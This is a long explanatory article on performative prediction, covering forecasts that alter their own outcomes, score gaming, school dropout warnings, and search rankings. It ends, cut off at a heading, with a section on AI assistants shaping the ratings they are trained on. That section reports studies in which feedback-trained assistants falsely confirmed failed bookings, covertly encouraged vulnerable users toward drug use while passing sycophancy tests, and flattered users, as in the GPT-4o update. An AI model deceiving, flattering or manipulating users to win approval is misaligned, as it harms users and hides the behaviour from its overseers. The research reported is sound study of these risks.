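Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. Under squared error, the forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected penalty, 0.09, so the score gives the newspaper no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank. The newspaper gets its lowest expected penalty, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the probability of a run 94.6%.

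Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some cases, even when only one honest forecast exists and the forecast's influence on the outcome is dampened. If the outcome's response to the forecast is a smooth function chosen at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it lies at the edge of the range. Errors of more than 5–10% were common in their simulations. For yes-or-no events with limited feedback, they could design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, but they showed that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also gives a simple class of rules for yes-or-no events that removes the incentive to manipulate.

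A stable forecast, by contrast, is honest in this setting because it equals the probability that results from publishing it. A forecaster whose job is to inform people therefore has good reason to want stability, but stability doesn't determine which of the bank's honest forecasts to publish.

### Committing to use a score less

In the score model, steering has a better effect. The college's estimate of an applicant's quality is the score times the decision weight, w, minus a constant for average inflation. This estimate misses a fraction 1 − w of each applicant's difference from the average quality. It also wrongly includes m·w² times the applicant's difference in gaming ability. If quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the average squared error, as a share of the variation in quality, is

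error = (1 − w)² + k·w⁴

With k = 1, the stable weight is 0.682, but the best weight is 0.590. The table shows what happens if the college starts with a given weight and then refits it.

| Weight in use | Error | Refitted weight | Error the refit promises | Error once applicants respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.590 | 0.289 | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.370 |
| 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
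| 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.313 |

Frankel and Kartik explain why the best weight lies below the stable one. At the stable weight, the college makes the best use of the scores it receives, so a small change in the weight does almost no harm. But a lower weight reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. Lowering the weight from 0.682 to 0.672 cuts the unexplained variation in quality by about 0.006, while using the scores imperfectly adds back less than 0.001.

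The college therefore has to commit to a weight that looks too low afterwards. If it uses a weight of 0.590, its data show that 0.742 would have been more accurate. But if it then raises the weight, the next applicants game the score more and the error rises to 0.370. At its optimum, the video platform exaggerated to make people predictable, whereas the college learns more about applicants' quality at its optimum, because the score now explains 74% of the variation in quality instead of 68%.

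In this example, commitment lowers the error by only 9%. Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be far larger if the parties who are best at gaming are nearly always the worst in quality. In the extreme case, using the stable weight is hardly better than ignoring the score, while using the best weight gives almost perfect accuracy.

The advice also depends on what the college wants to estimate. With m = 1 and no correlation, the college should give the score more weight than the stable point does, rather than less, once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what it is trying to estimate. A government that counts the effort people waste on gaming has a reason to give the score less weight than the college would.

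Competition makes the commitment hard to keep. Suppose a hundred small colleges all use a weight of 0.590. If one of them switches to 0.742, applicants barely change their behaviour, because the other 99 colleges matter more to them, and that college's error falls from 0.289 to about 0.258. Every college has the same incentive, and when they all act on it, gaming increases until they reach the stable weight, where the error is 0.318. Frankel and Kartik suggest that admissions may therefore become less accurate as the number of competing colleges grows. Governments could intervene, or the colleges could agree on a common weight, though that would be a form of collusion. A dominant search engine needs such an agreement less, because websites adapt specifically to its ranking.

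### Searching for the optimum

Retraining will not find the optimum, so an engineer has to look for it by deploying different models. One method is to try slightly different versions of the current model and move toward the one with the lowest error in use. This works if the performative risk is bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. Miller and colleagues proved that the risk has this shape for a broad class of distribution maps if ε is at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit for retraining. For some kinds of response, it has this shape no matter how strong the feedback is.

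They also proposed a faster method, which estimates the distribution map from trials and then calculates the best model. If the video platform's engineers knew that viewers' response to θ was linear, two trials would be enough. Fans watch 70% of the time at θ = 0 and 74% at θ = 0.2, so ε is 0.2, and the formula gives an optimum of 0.333, which nobody has tried. If the assumed shape is wrong, more data will not remove the resulting error. Even so, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that a slightly wrong map can work better than a search that makes no assumptions when data are scarce.

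When the performative risk has several dips, the engineer must search more widely but can rule out some models without trying them. Data from the stable point show how any other model would do if people did not react, and the sensitivity limits how much their reaction could help. On the original platform, the error of a model at distance d from the stable point exceeds the stable model's by at least d² − 0.2d. Any model more than 0.2 away is therefore worse, so the search can stay between 0.05 and 0.45. Jagadeesan and colleagues built a search algorithm on this idea.

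Every trial involves real people, who may be refused loans if the model turns out to be bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest using methods from safe reinforcement learning to limit this harm, but they describe this as future work.

### Accuracy and welfare

Even a model with no error can be bad for the people it classifies. The hypothetical lender from the discussion of cutoffs makes money on borrowers whose natural scores are above 600, and everyone can add up to 40 points. A cutoff of 640 sorts borrowers perfectly, since all the good ones and only the good ones can reach it. But a borrower with a natural score of 610 now has to add 30 points to get a loan that she would have repaid anyway. Computer scientists call this extra effort required of qualified people the social burden. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Jagadeesan and colleagues found that, within a broad class of assumptions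 about behaviour, assuming borrowers are perfectly strategic leads to the highest social burden. Assuming noisier responses leads to less demanding rules.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a stable model can be much less accurate for one group than for another and can severely polarise the population. Common fairness methods can help, but they may also fail and stop the model from being stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a related result by Liu and colleagues about lending. A rule that equalises some statistic between groups may not help a disadvantaged group in the long run, because a default harms the borrower as well as the bank.

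De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, reject the search for equilibrium as the main response to performativity. Drawing on work with governments, they argue that institutions should judge a model by comparing its effects with those of their previous practice. They cite a system for reducing pre-trial detention, which its developers compared with the courts' existing way of setting priorities. It counted as a success because the detained population became smaller and more equitable. On this view, the choice of what to minimise is political and belongs to the people with a stake in the result.

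One reply is that the mathematics allows losses other than prediction error. The newspaper could add a penalty for the harm that a bank run causes. A penalty of 0.03, on the scale of squared error, is enough to change its best forecast from 100% to about 3%, which lowers the probability of a run to about 8%. The bank is much safer, but the newspaper is still not giving an honest forecast. Someone also has to decide how bad a bank run is, a choice that De Unánue and Sobrino call political.

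Another reply is that steering can serve the people it affects. Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, propose that policymakers use their influence over a population to reduce inequities in the long term. Definitions of fairness that conflict when the population is fixed can become compatible if the policy changes the population. The proposal assumes that the policymaker wants to reduce inequities and knows how people will respond.

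De Unánue and Sobrino still see a use for stability. If using a model changes the conditions under which it was evaluated, every evaluation seems to go out of date as soon as it is finished. They propose looking for a model whose predictions hold up once people act on them, continuing to monitor its effects, and giving the institution in charge the power to change the objective.

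## How can one find out how far a prediction moves its own target?

In the video platform example, the engineers could calculate the effect of steering because they knew how viewers respond. A real company has to estimate that response. If its ordinary records contain only people's features and what happened to them, the company cannot tell whether a forecast would have come true anyway or came true because it was made.

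Suppose a lender predicts a 10% risk of default for salaried borrowers and 30% for seasonal workers, and charges interest in proportion. In world A, the interest rate has no effect on who defaults. In world B, more expensive loans are harder to repay, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the real risk. Seasonal workers in world B have a 15% risk from their circumstances and another 15 points from the prediction. Salaried borrowers have 5 points from each.

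| | Prediction | Defaults in world A | Defaults in world B | World A if everyone is predicted 10% | World B if everyone is predicted 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Seasonal | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The lender's records are the same in both worlds, however many borrowers they cover. They would differ only if the lender changed its predictions. A lender in world B that relied on its old records would expect 30% of seasonal workers to default under the new model, 10 points more than actually would. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that this kind of error grows with the strength of the feedback and with the distance between the old and new predictions. Here, each one-point change in the prediction moves the default rate by half a point, so a 20-point change produces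 the 10-point error.

### Recording the predictions

Their remedy starts with record-keeping. The lender stores each prediction next to the borrower's features and the eventual outcome. It then fits a second model, which predicts the outcome from the features and the first model's prediction together. The aim is to estimate

M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome for people with features x if the forecaster gave them the prediction ŷ

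For seasonal workers, M is 30% in world A regardless of the prediction, and 15% plus half the prediction in world B. A lender that knew M could work out the effect of a new model before using it on anyone.

Storing the predictions is necessary but not enough. Every seasonal worker in the lender's records has a prediction of 30%, so nobody can tell the effect of being a seasonal worker from the effect of being rated a 30% risk. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that this problem arises whenever a fixed rule turns each set of features into a single prediction, unless something more is known about the rule or the response. Adding the prediction as an input can make matters worse. When they simulated a linear rule of this kind, the second model attributed the whole pattern to the predictions. A lender that made the same mistake would expect seasonal workers to default at a rate of 10% once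 it predicted 10% for them, and would be wrong by 20 percentage points in world A and by 10 in world B.

Randomising the predictions solves the problem. Suppose that the lender picks half of its seasonal workers by lot and treats them as 20% risks. In world A, 30% of them still default, but in world B only 25% do. The lender learns only about predictions that it sometimes makes, so this trial would not show what happens at a prediction of 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, the lender would need about 1,250 borrowers in each half. If it changed the prediction by only 1 point, to be cautious, it would need about 130,000 in each half.

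Random interest rates would be hard to defend to a borrower or a regulator, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that current rules for lenders prohibit them. Predictions may already contain some randomness for other reasons, for example because a company adds noise to protect privacy. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner worked on estimating performativity without randomisation in a 2024 paper, which the survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) cites.

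When predictions come in a few categories, one can also estimate their effect by comparing people just on either side of a cutoff. For example, the lender might charge a higher rate to people who earn less than a certain amount. Borrowers just below that cutoff are otherwise almost the same as those just above it, so a sudden jump in defaults at the cutoff is probably an effect of the rate. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It gives the effect only near the cutoff. To extend it to everyone, one has to assume that the prediction adds the same amount to each person's risk.

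A prediction's effect is hardest to estimate when the prediction is continuous and comes from a fixed rule, but an assumption about shapes sometimes makes it possible. Let x be a borrower's debt and ŷ the predicted default rate, and suppose that the actual default rate is a·x + b·ŷ, where b is the prediction's effect. If the model is a straight line, ŷ = c·x, the recorded default rate is a line with slope a + b·c, and more data won't separate a from b. If the model is a curve, ŷ = x², the recorded rate is a·x + b·x², and b can be read from the coefficient on x². This works only if debt's own effect on defaults is linear. The model must be more complicated than the reality it describes, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think is common in modern machine learning. That assumption is risky for a lender that chose a curved model because past defaults followed a curve, and it can't be tested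 with the same records.

The method also assumes that predictions don't change people's features, which excludes gaming, and that nobody's outcome depends on what the forecaster predicted for somebody else. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested it on American census records with invented responses added. The tests showed that the method finds the effect when its conditions hold, but they didn't measure how strong such effects are in the real world. Even when the conditions hold, the researchers advise changing a model in small steps, because the estimates become less reliable further from the predictions already tried.

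### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's public schools provide one of the few large tests on real people. From 2012, the state's education department estimated every public middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, attendance and family income. It labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk. About 11% got the high-risk label, and the department advised schools to attend to them first. A good warning system should make some of its own predictions wrong, because students it marks as likely to drop out should get help and then graduate.

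Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 eighth-graders to see who graduated. The risk labels sorted the students well. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. Students at every risk level also graduated more often than predicted. Successful warnings would explain this, but so would a badly calibrated model, and as in the lender's case, the outcomes alone don't show which is responsible.

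To separate the two, Perdomo and colleagues used the cutoffs between labels. The system labeled a student high risk if the score plus a margin of about 0.03 was below 0.785, low risk if the score minus that margin was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. A student with a score of 0.754 was labeled high risk and one with 0.756 moderate risk, although the two students hardly differed. Unlike Colombia's poverty scores, these scores did not bunch at the cutoffs, and students on either side had similar attendance and backgrounds.

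The table shows the estimated effect of the high-risk label on the chance of graduating on time, for students within various distances of the cutoff.

| Distance from cutoff | Students | Effect (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| 0.01 (main estimate) | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 | −2.5 to 7.3 |

Changing a student's label from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. An effect of 5 points would be large, roughly the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But every interval includes zero, and the estimate for the high-risk label halves when the comparison includes more students. Although the study began with 215,000 students, fewer than 1% were close enough to the cutoff to be included in the main estimate.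 If the true effect is 4.8 points, Perdomo and colleagues would have needed about four times as many students near the cutoff for an 80% chance of detecting it.

They also tried predicting from predictions. A model given the state's scores and labels along with the students' features predicted graduation no better than one given the features alone. This is weak evidence that the warnings did nothing, because the scores came from a fixed rule each year. The rule changed only when it was refit each year, and those changes may have been too small to reveal an effect.

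A counsellor might arrange tutoring for a student labelled high-risk, but a teacher might also come to expect less of her, and the study measures only their combined effect. The study's estimate could also overstate the gain to the state as a whole. If a counsellor spends an hour with a student just below the cutoff instead of one just above it, the gap between them widens even if the total number of graduates stays the same.

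### What an individual score adds

The study's more surprising result came from testing whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as size, budget and average test scores. Among the 11% of students each model ranked most at risk, 61% of the full model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the school-and-district model's group.

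The full model is better at finding future dropouts, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. Suppose tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless that chance is already close to 100%. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, so tutoring 11% of a grade would produce about 360 extra graduates, whichever model was used to choose them. Information about a student's school predicts dropout so well because Wisconsin's districts are so unequal. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of all its dropouts.

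The argument depends on help working about equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that it might even work better for the students picked by school, who have higher attendance and test scores and so may be nearer to graduating. Choosing by school also misses struggling students in good schools. In the test data, 10% of students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not rated high-risk by the other. Perdomo and colleagues expect those schools to have more staff time for these students.

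Individual scores had a further drawback in Wisconsin. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students closer to 0.6. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have reached the White students sooner, although both groups needed help equally.

Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts would also be much easier to act on. A state can give a failing school smaller classes or better buildings, but it can't do that for a single student. Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. Where schools are more alike, information about the school would predict less, and individual scores might be more useful.

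### Performative power

In Wisconsin the question was what one label did to one student. For a search engine or a social network, regulators may want to know how much the company could change people's behaviour if it chose to. Performative power is a measure of this. Let z₀(q) be what user q does now, and zₐ(q) what the same user would do if the platform took action a. Then

performative power = the largest average of |z₀(q) − zₐ(q)| over all users, for any action a in a given set

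A platform's power depends on which actions are considered. For example, it may have a different amount of power over clicks when it reorders results than when it removes them. Power also differs from the sensitivity ε, which measures how much the data shift for each unit of change in the model. A platform can have a high ε but little power if it can make only small changes.

The European Commission's case against Google raised a similar question about how far a search result's position changes the number of people who click on it. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison services down its search results, often by several places, while showing its own service in prominent boxes. The effect on rivals depended on how many clicks they lost by being moved down. Google disputed the Commission's analysis, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision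 in 2024.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, in *An engine not a camera*, measured this without Google's help. They wrote a Chrome extension that picks an arrangement at random for each search. It may leave the results page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. The change takes about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice, and a repeated search gets the same arrangement. More than 80 people used the extension for five months and made about 57,000 searches.

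On Google, the top result lost 42% of its clicks when it moved down one place and more than half when it moved down two. On searches where advertisements or shopping boxes normally appear, it lost 66% when the researchers combined these with a lower position. The effects were larger on Bing but less certain, because participants seldom used it.

These percentages are relative to the clicks the result had before. Suppose the top result normally gets 40 clicks per 100 searches. A 42% loss is about 17 clicks, so Google's performative power over that click is at least 0.17. It could be higher. If the result lost 20 clicks after the swap but gained 3 from other people, the net loss would be 17, but 23 searches would have ended differently. Google could also choose arrangements that the experiment did not try, such as moving a result down five places.

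People's clicks depend partly on the order of the results, not only on which result suits them best, so a search engine that uses clicks to evaluate its ranking is partly measuring the effect of that ranking. The top result may still be a good one, but its lead in clicks exaggerates how much better it is than the others.

The experiment is a limited guide to Google's power over the public. About 80 people is a small sample, however many searches they make. The analysis also assumes that one altered search does not affect how a person behaves in the next, which is reasonable for an occasional swap that nobody notices. But if Google demoted a good result for years, some users might learn to look further down the page and others might forget that the site existed, so the lasting effect could be smaller or larger than 42%.

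### Changing people and learning about them

A forecaster that wants to measure its influence has to work with data that its influence has already changed. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, asked how much this limits what it can learn. They consider a model fitted to a sample, such as job seekers in Bavaria, which an agency then wants to use in all of Germany. Statisticians normally limit the difference between the model's error in the sample and in the population by a term that shrinks as the sample grows. Rodemann and colleagues proved that reactions to the predictions add a second term:

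error in population − error in sample ≤ sampling term + response term

The response term grows with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the predictions. A larger sample does not remove the term if the same share of people respond. Further rounds of retraining on the changed sample can increase it, and when feedback is strong it grows exponentially.

The bound has to cover the worst case, in which the sample and the population respond in opposite ways. Suppose a navigation company tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco, who trust its predictions and make them come true. It then releases the model to the whole Bay Area, where drivers respond in ways that make the predictions false. The model would look excellent in the test but fail after release.

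Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the model with the best guarantee is the first one, fitted before anyone had reacted. Later rounds are still useful because they give a better estimate of the share of people who respond to predictions, which tightens the guarantee.

They illustrated the bound with records from Germany's employment agency, where a prediction of long unemployment can lead to a place on a training course. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 3% (1,816) had at least one changed entry in their records two weeks later. With 95% confidence, the model's error in the population would exceed its error in the sample by at most 0.30, of which 0.01 came from the sampling term and 0.29 from the response term. These errors are measured in log loss, and a forecaster who gives every yes-or-no event a 50% chance has a log loss of 0.69. The bound therefore can't guarantee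 that a model with an error of 0.40 in the sample would do better than guessing in the population.

Rodemann and colleagues stress that this is an illustration, not a measurement of what the predictions did. People's records can change for reasons unrelated to any forecast in the two weeks after they lose a job. In a second exercise, they simulated the courses, assumed that everyone who took one found work, and varied the share of job seekers who got a place from 1% to 50%. The guarantee weakened as more people got help. An employment agency may well accept that, since its purpose is to get people into work.

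The trade-off need not contradict the case for randomised predictions, which change people in order to learn about them, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Rodemann and colleagues assume almost nothing about how people respond, except that small changes in the model have small effects, so every response adds to the uncertainty. An agency that allocated some course places by lot could instead learn from the response, by comparing the people who got a place with those who did not.

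### Why there are so few field measurements

Measurements of how predictions affect people's lives are scarce, mainly because institutions have not kept the necessary records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the datasets researchers commonly use seldom include the predictions in use at the time. In 2026, Rodemann and colleagues gave the same reason for offering only an illustration. Wisconsin kept its predictions, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how the schools used them. So if the high-risk label had no effect, nobody can tell whether the schools ignored it or tried something that failed.

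Randomised trials don't need all of these records, because they compare places that have a prediction system with places that don't. Perdomo and colleagues describe two trials of dropout warnings in American schools. In one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not change. The other followed 41 schools for two years and came to similar conclusions. Neither lasted long enough to show who graduated, and many of the schools in the larger trial had trouble implementing the system.

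Clicks are much easier to study than graduation. Other researchers had already measured the effect of a result's position on the travel site Expedia, using public data from searches that showed results in random order. A search has an outcome within seconds and the same person may search many times a day, whereas an eighth-grader graduates once, four years or more after the prediction. The best measurements therefore come from settings where each prediction matters least to the person it is about.

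## What happens when an AI system can influence the feedback it is judged by?

An AI assistant gets feedback almost as quickly as a search engine does. Users can rate any answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the company can count how many users come back the next week. Companies use these numbers to compare versions of an assistant, and some also train the next version on the ratings.

An assistant's ratings can rise even when users are no better served, not only when its answers improve. One way to raise them is to give pleasing answers. Someone who asks whether she was right to walk out on her sister may rate a plain yes higher than more useful advice. Such answers can also change what users want or rely on. After months of them, she may have stopped asking her friends and may find any other kind of reply annoying. The answers can also change who stays to give ratings, since a user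 who can't stand flattery may leave and stop giving low ones. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* calls a change in the person an individual feedback loop. It calls a change in who stays a sampling feedback loop, which in extreme cases removes a whole group from the training data.

### What an A/B test measures

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. In an invented example, an assistant that gives candid answers has 1,000 users, of whom 600 prefer candour and 400 prefer reassurance. Users who prefer candour approve of 70% of its answers, and those who prefer reassurance approve of 50%. For a new version that flatters people, the figures are 50% and 75%.

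Over three months, a fifth of each group stops using the candid version. The company gives the flattering version to a similar 1,000 people. That version leads 100 of them to switch from preferring candour to preferring reassurance, and 200 of the remaining 500 who prefer candour leave. Each version ends up with 800 users.

| Users | Prefer candour | Prefer reassurance | Approval of candid answers | Approval of flattering answers |
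|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 600 | 400 | 62% | 60% |
| After three months of candour | 480 | 320 | 62% | 60% |
| After three months of flattery | 300 | 500 | 57.5% | 65.6% |

In the A/B test, the candid version scores 62% with its own users and the flattering version scores 65.6% with its own. The flattering version wins, although the original users preferred the candid one. The flattering version's answers are no more popular with either group than they were on the first day. Of the 5.6 points it has gained since then, 2.5 came from changing what people wanted and 3.1 from losing people who disliked it.

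The test is a valid experiment, because the flattering version does cause more approval. But that doesn't mean it serves people better, since each version's score comes from users whom that version has shaped. Retention doesn't reveal the problem here, because both versions lose the same number of people, though they lose different ones.

A test on old logs has the opposite fault. It estimates how past users would have rated the new answers, using human raters or a preference model (a model trained to predict what people will prefer). In the example, the candid version would win this test by two points. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, a test on old logs measures only learning, whereas an A/B test measures learning and steering together. But using old logs does not prevent answers that merely please from scoring well. If people liked flattery in the past, they will already have rated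 it highly.

Once the company releases the flattering version to everyone, the bottom row of the table describes all its users. An engineer who then tries the candid version on them for a few days will see it lose by 8 points. The data now support the flattering version, and the engineer has no sign that the original users would have disagreed.

The result also depends on the length of the test. After a week, few users would have changed or left, so the A/B test would agree with the old logs and the company would keep the candid version. A short test is less exposed to steering, but it ends before many of the harms of bad advice appear. If users who prefer candour had approved of 60% of the flattering answers instead of 50%, the flattering version would have won in the first week by 66% to 62%, even if half of its users later regretted following its advice. A company that runs one short test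 after another also starts each test with users whom earlier versions have shaped. Both versions in the new test get these same altered users, so comparing the versions cannot reveal how users have slowly changed.

### Experiments with simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system will start changing its users to improve its score. The incentive to change users may exist but have no effect, for example because the training method accounts only for immediate results.

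In one experiment, an agent played a simple game in which it either cooperated or defected in each round. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and earned it a full point in the next round. The agent was trained on the current round's reward alone, so it should have defected every time, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Large populations of agents often came to cooperate, although the reward was the same as before. Selection may have favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. It was not the only cause, since agents trained with another simple learning method cooperated in three of five runs without selection.

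Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service whose readers became more interested in whatever topic it put first and visited less often if they disliked that topic. They tested whether selecting for accuracy would strengthen these built-in effects. With selection, predictions became accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster, and interests changed more in total. When systems with and without selection were compared at equal accuracy, selection caused extra change only in those that were right more than 60% of the time, so a test on a weaker system could miss the problem.

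A company that runs A/B tests and keeps each winner is selecting in much the same way. Even if it trains every version only on immediate ratings, it could end up with an assistant that changes its users.

Other recommenders learn to maximise engagement over a long period, which gives them a direct incentive to change people's tastes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that the usual measures of engagement ignore such changes, so a system could completely overwrite someone's tastes and still score well if she stayed engaged. In the paper's simulations, users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by leading them towards those tastes. The table gives the average total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of tastes.

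| Recommender | Tastes at the time of choosing | Tastes at the start | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender was clearly better by the usual measure, shown in the first column of figures, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. Those tastes are not necessarily the right standard, because tastes change anyway, so Carroll and colleagues also worked out how they would have developed under random recommendations. The long-term recommender did even worse by that standard. The researchers had chosen a setting that rewards manipulation, and they could not guarantee that real users would react the same way. The recommender that optimized only for immediate engagement also changed users' tastes,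 though less.

Language models make the problem more personal, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with small models that had already had safety training. They collected each model's conversations with users simulated by other language models, retrained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the process.

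In one setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they could not see. They tended to give the assistant bad ratings when it mentioned the error, and within a few rounds it was telling them that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped giving false confirmations but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

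In another setting, users told the assistant about a temptation such as drug use, and only 2% of them gave good ratings for encouragement to give in. The assistant learned to recognise these users from the descriptions it received and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) were the same as before training.

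This can easily escape notice. For example, if encouragement raises approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 40% to 90%, overall approval rises by only one percentage point. A reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations can expect to find about two with vulnerable users, and has about a 13% chance of finding none.

Williams and colleagues experimented on simulated users rather than real ones, and they acknowledge that the simulated ratings do not represent how people in general would respond. Their argument depends only on a small minority of people rating like the simulated users. They also think paid raters are harder to exploit, because a model normally has no information about the individual who will judge its answers.

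### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

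OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers during training with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It made other changes at the same time, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

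The update then did well in tests on fixed sets of questions and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh these impressions against good results on everything it did measure. It released the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

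Pleasing answers are enough to explain the failure without steering. Tests on fixed questions, which cannot include steering, also did not detect it. Users also had little time to change before OpenAI withdrew the update. But OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to relying too much on short-term feedback and says that the company "did not fully account for how users’ interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

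All of this comes from the company itself, which called its diagnosis an early assessment. It published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

### Do people rate flattery more highly?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 AI models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than the people did. They also took the writer's side, on average, in 51% of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had decided that the writer was in the wrong.

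The researchers then ran two randomised experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single AI response to it. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The table shows how participants' average answers differed when the AI took their side.

| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
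|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

A company that looked only at ratings and return visits would conclude that the flattering model was better. Participants also called it objective or fair about as often as they did the other model, so many may not have noticed the flattery.

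In the live experiment, though, Cheng and colleagues told one model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference in results may therefore come from people's dislike of being condemned. A balanced model might have done better than the critical one, and perhaps as well as the flattering one. The study also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later came back or apologised to anyone.

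Evidence from ordinary use supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a user might form distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

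In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, and this held for all three kinds. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues did not assign anyone to a version at random, so the cause could be something else about these conversations or the people who had them. Such conversations also made up a growing share of the rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had changed or different people had started giving ratings, so the sampling problem affects research on ratings as well as the ratings themselves.

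Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, often to a partner or relative, and frequently regretted it at once. A thumbs-up given before they sent the message would not reflect that regret. In about 50 other cases, people came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distortions that the assistant had confirmed, and most still believed them when the conversation ended. Collecting their ratings later might not have helped, since they saw nothing to complain about.

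A preference model can reproduce the same bias without any users present. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential.

### Where ratings still track quality

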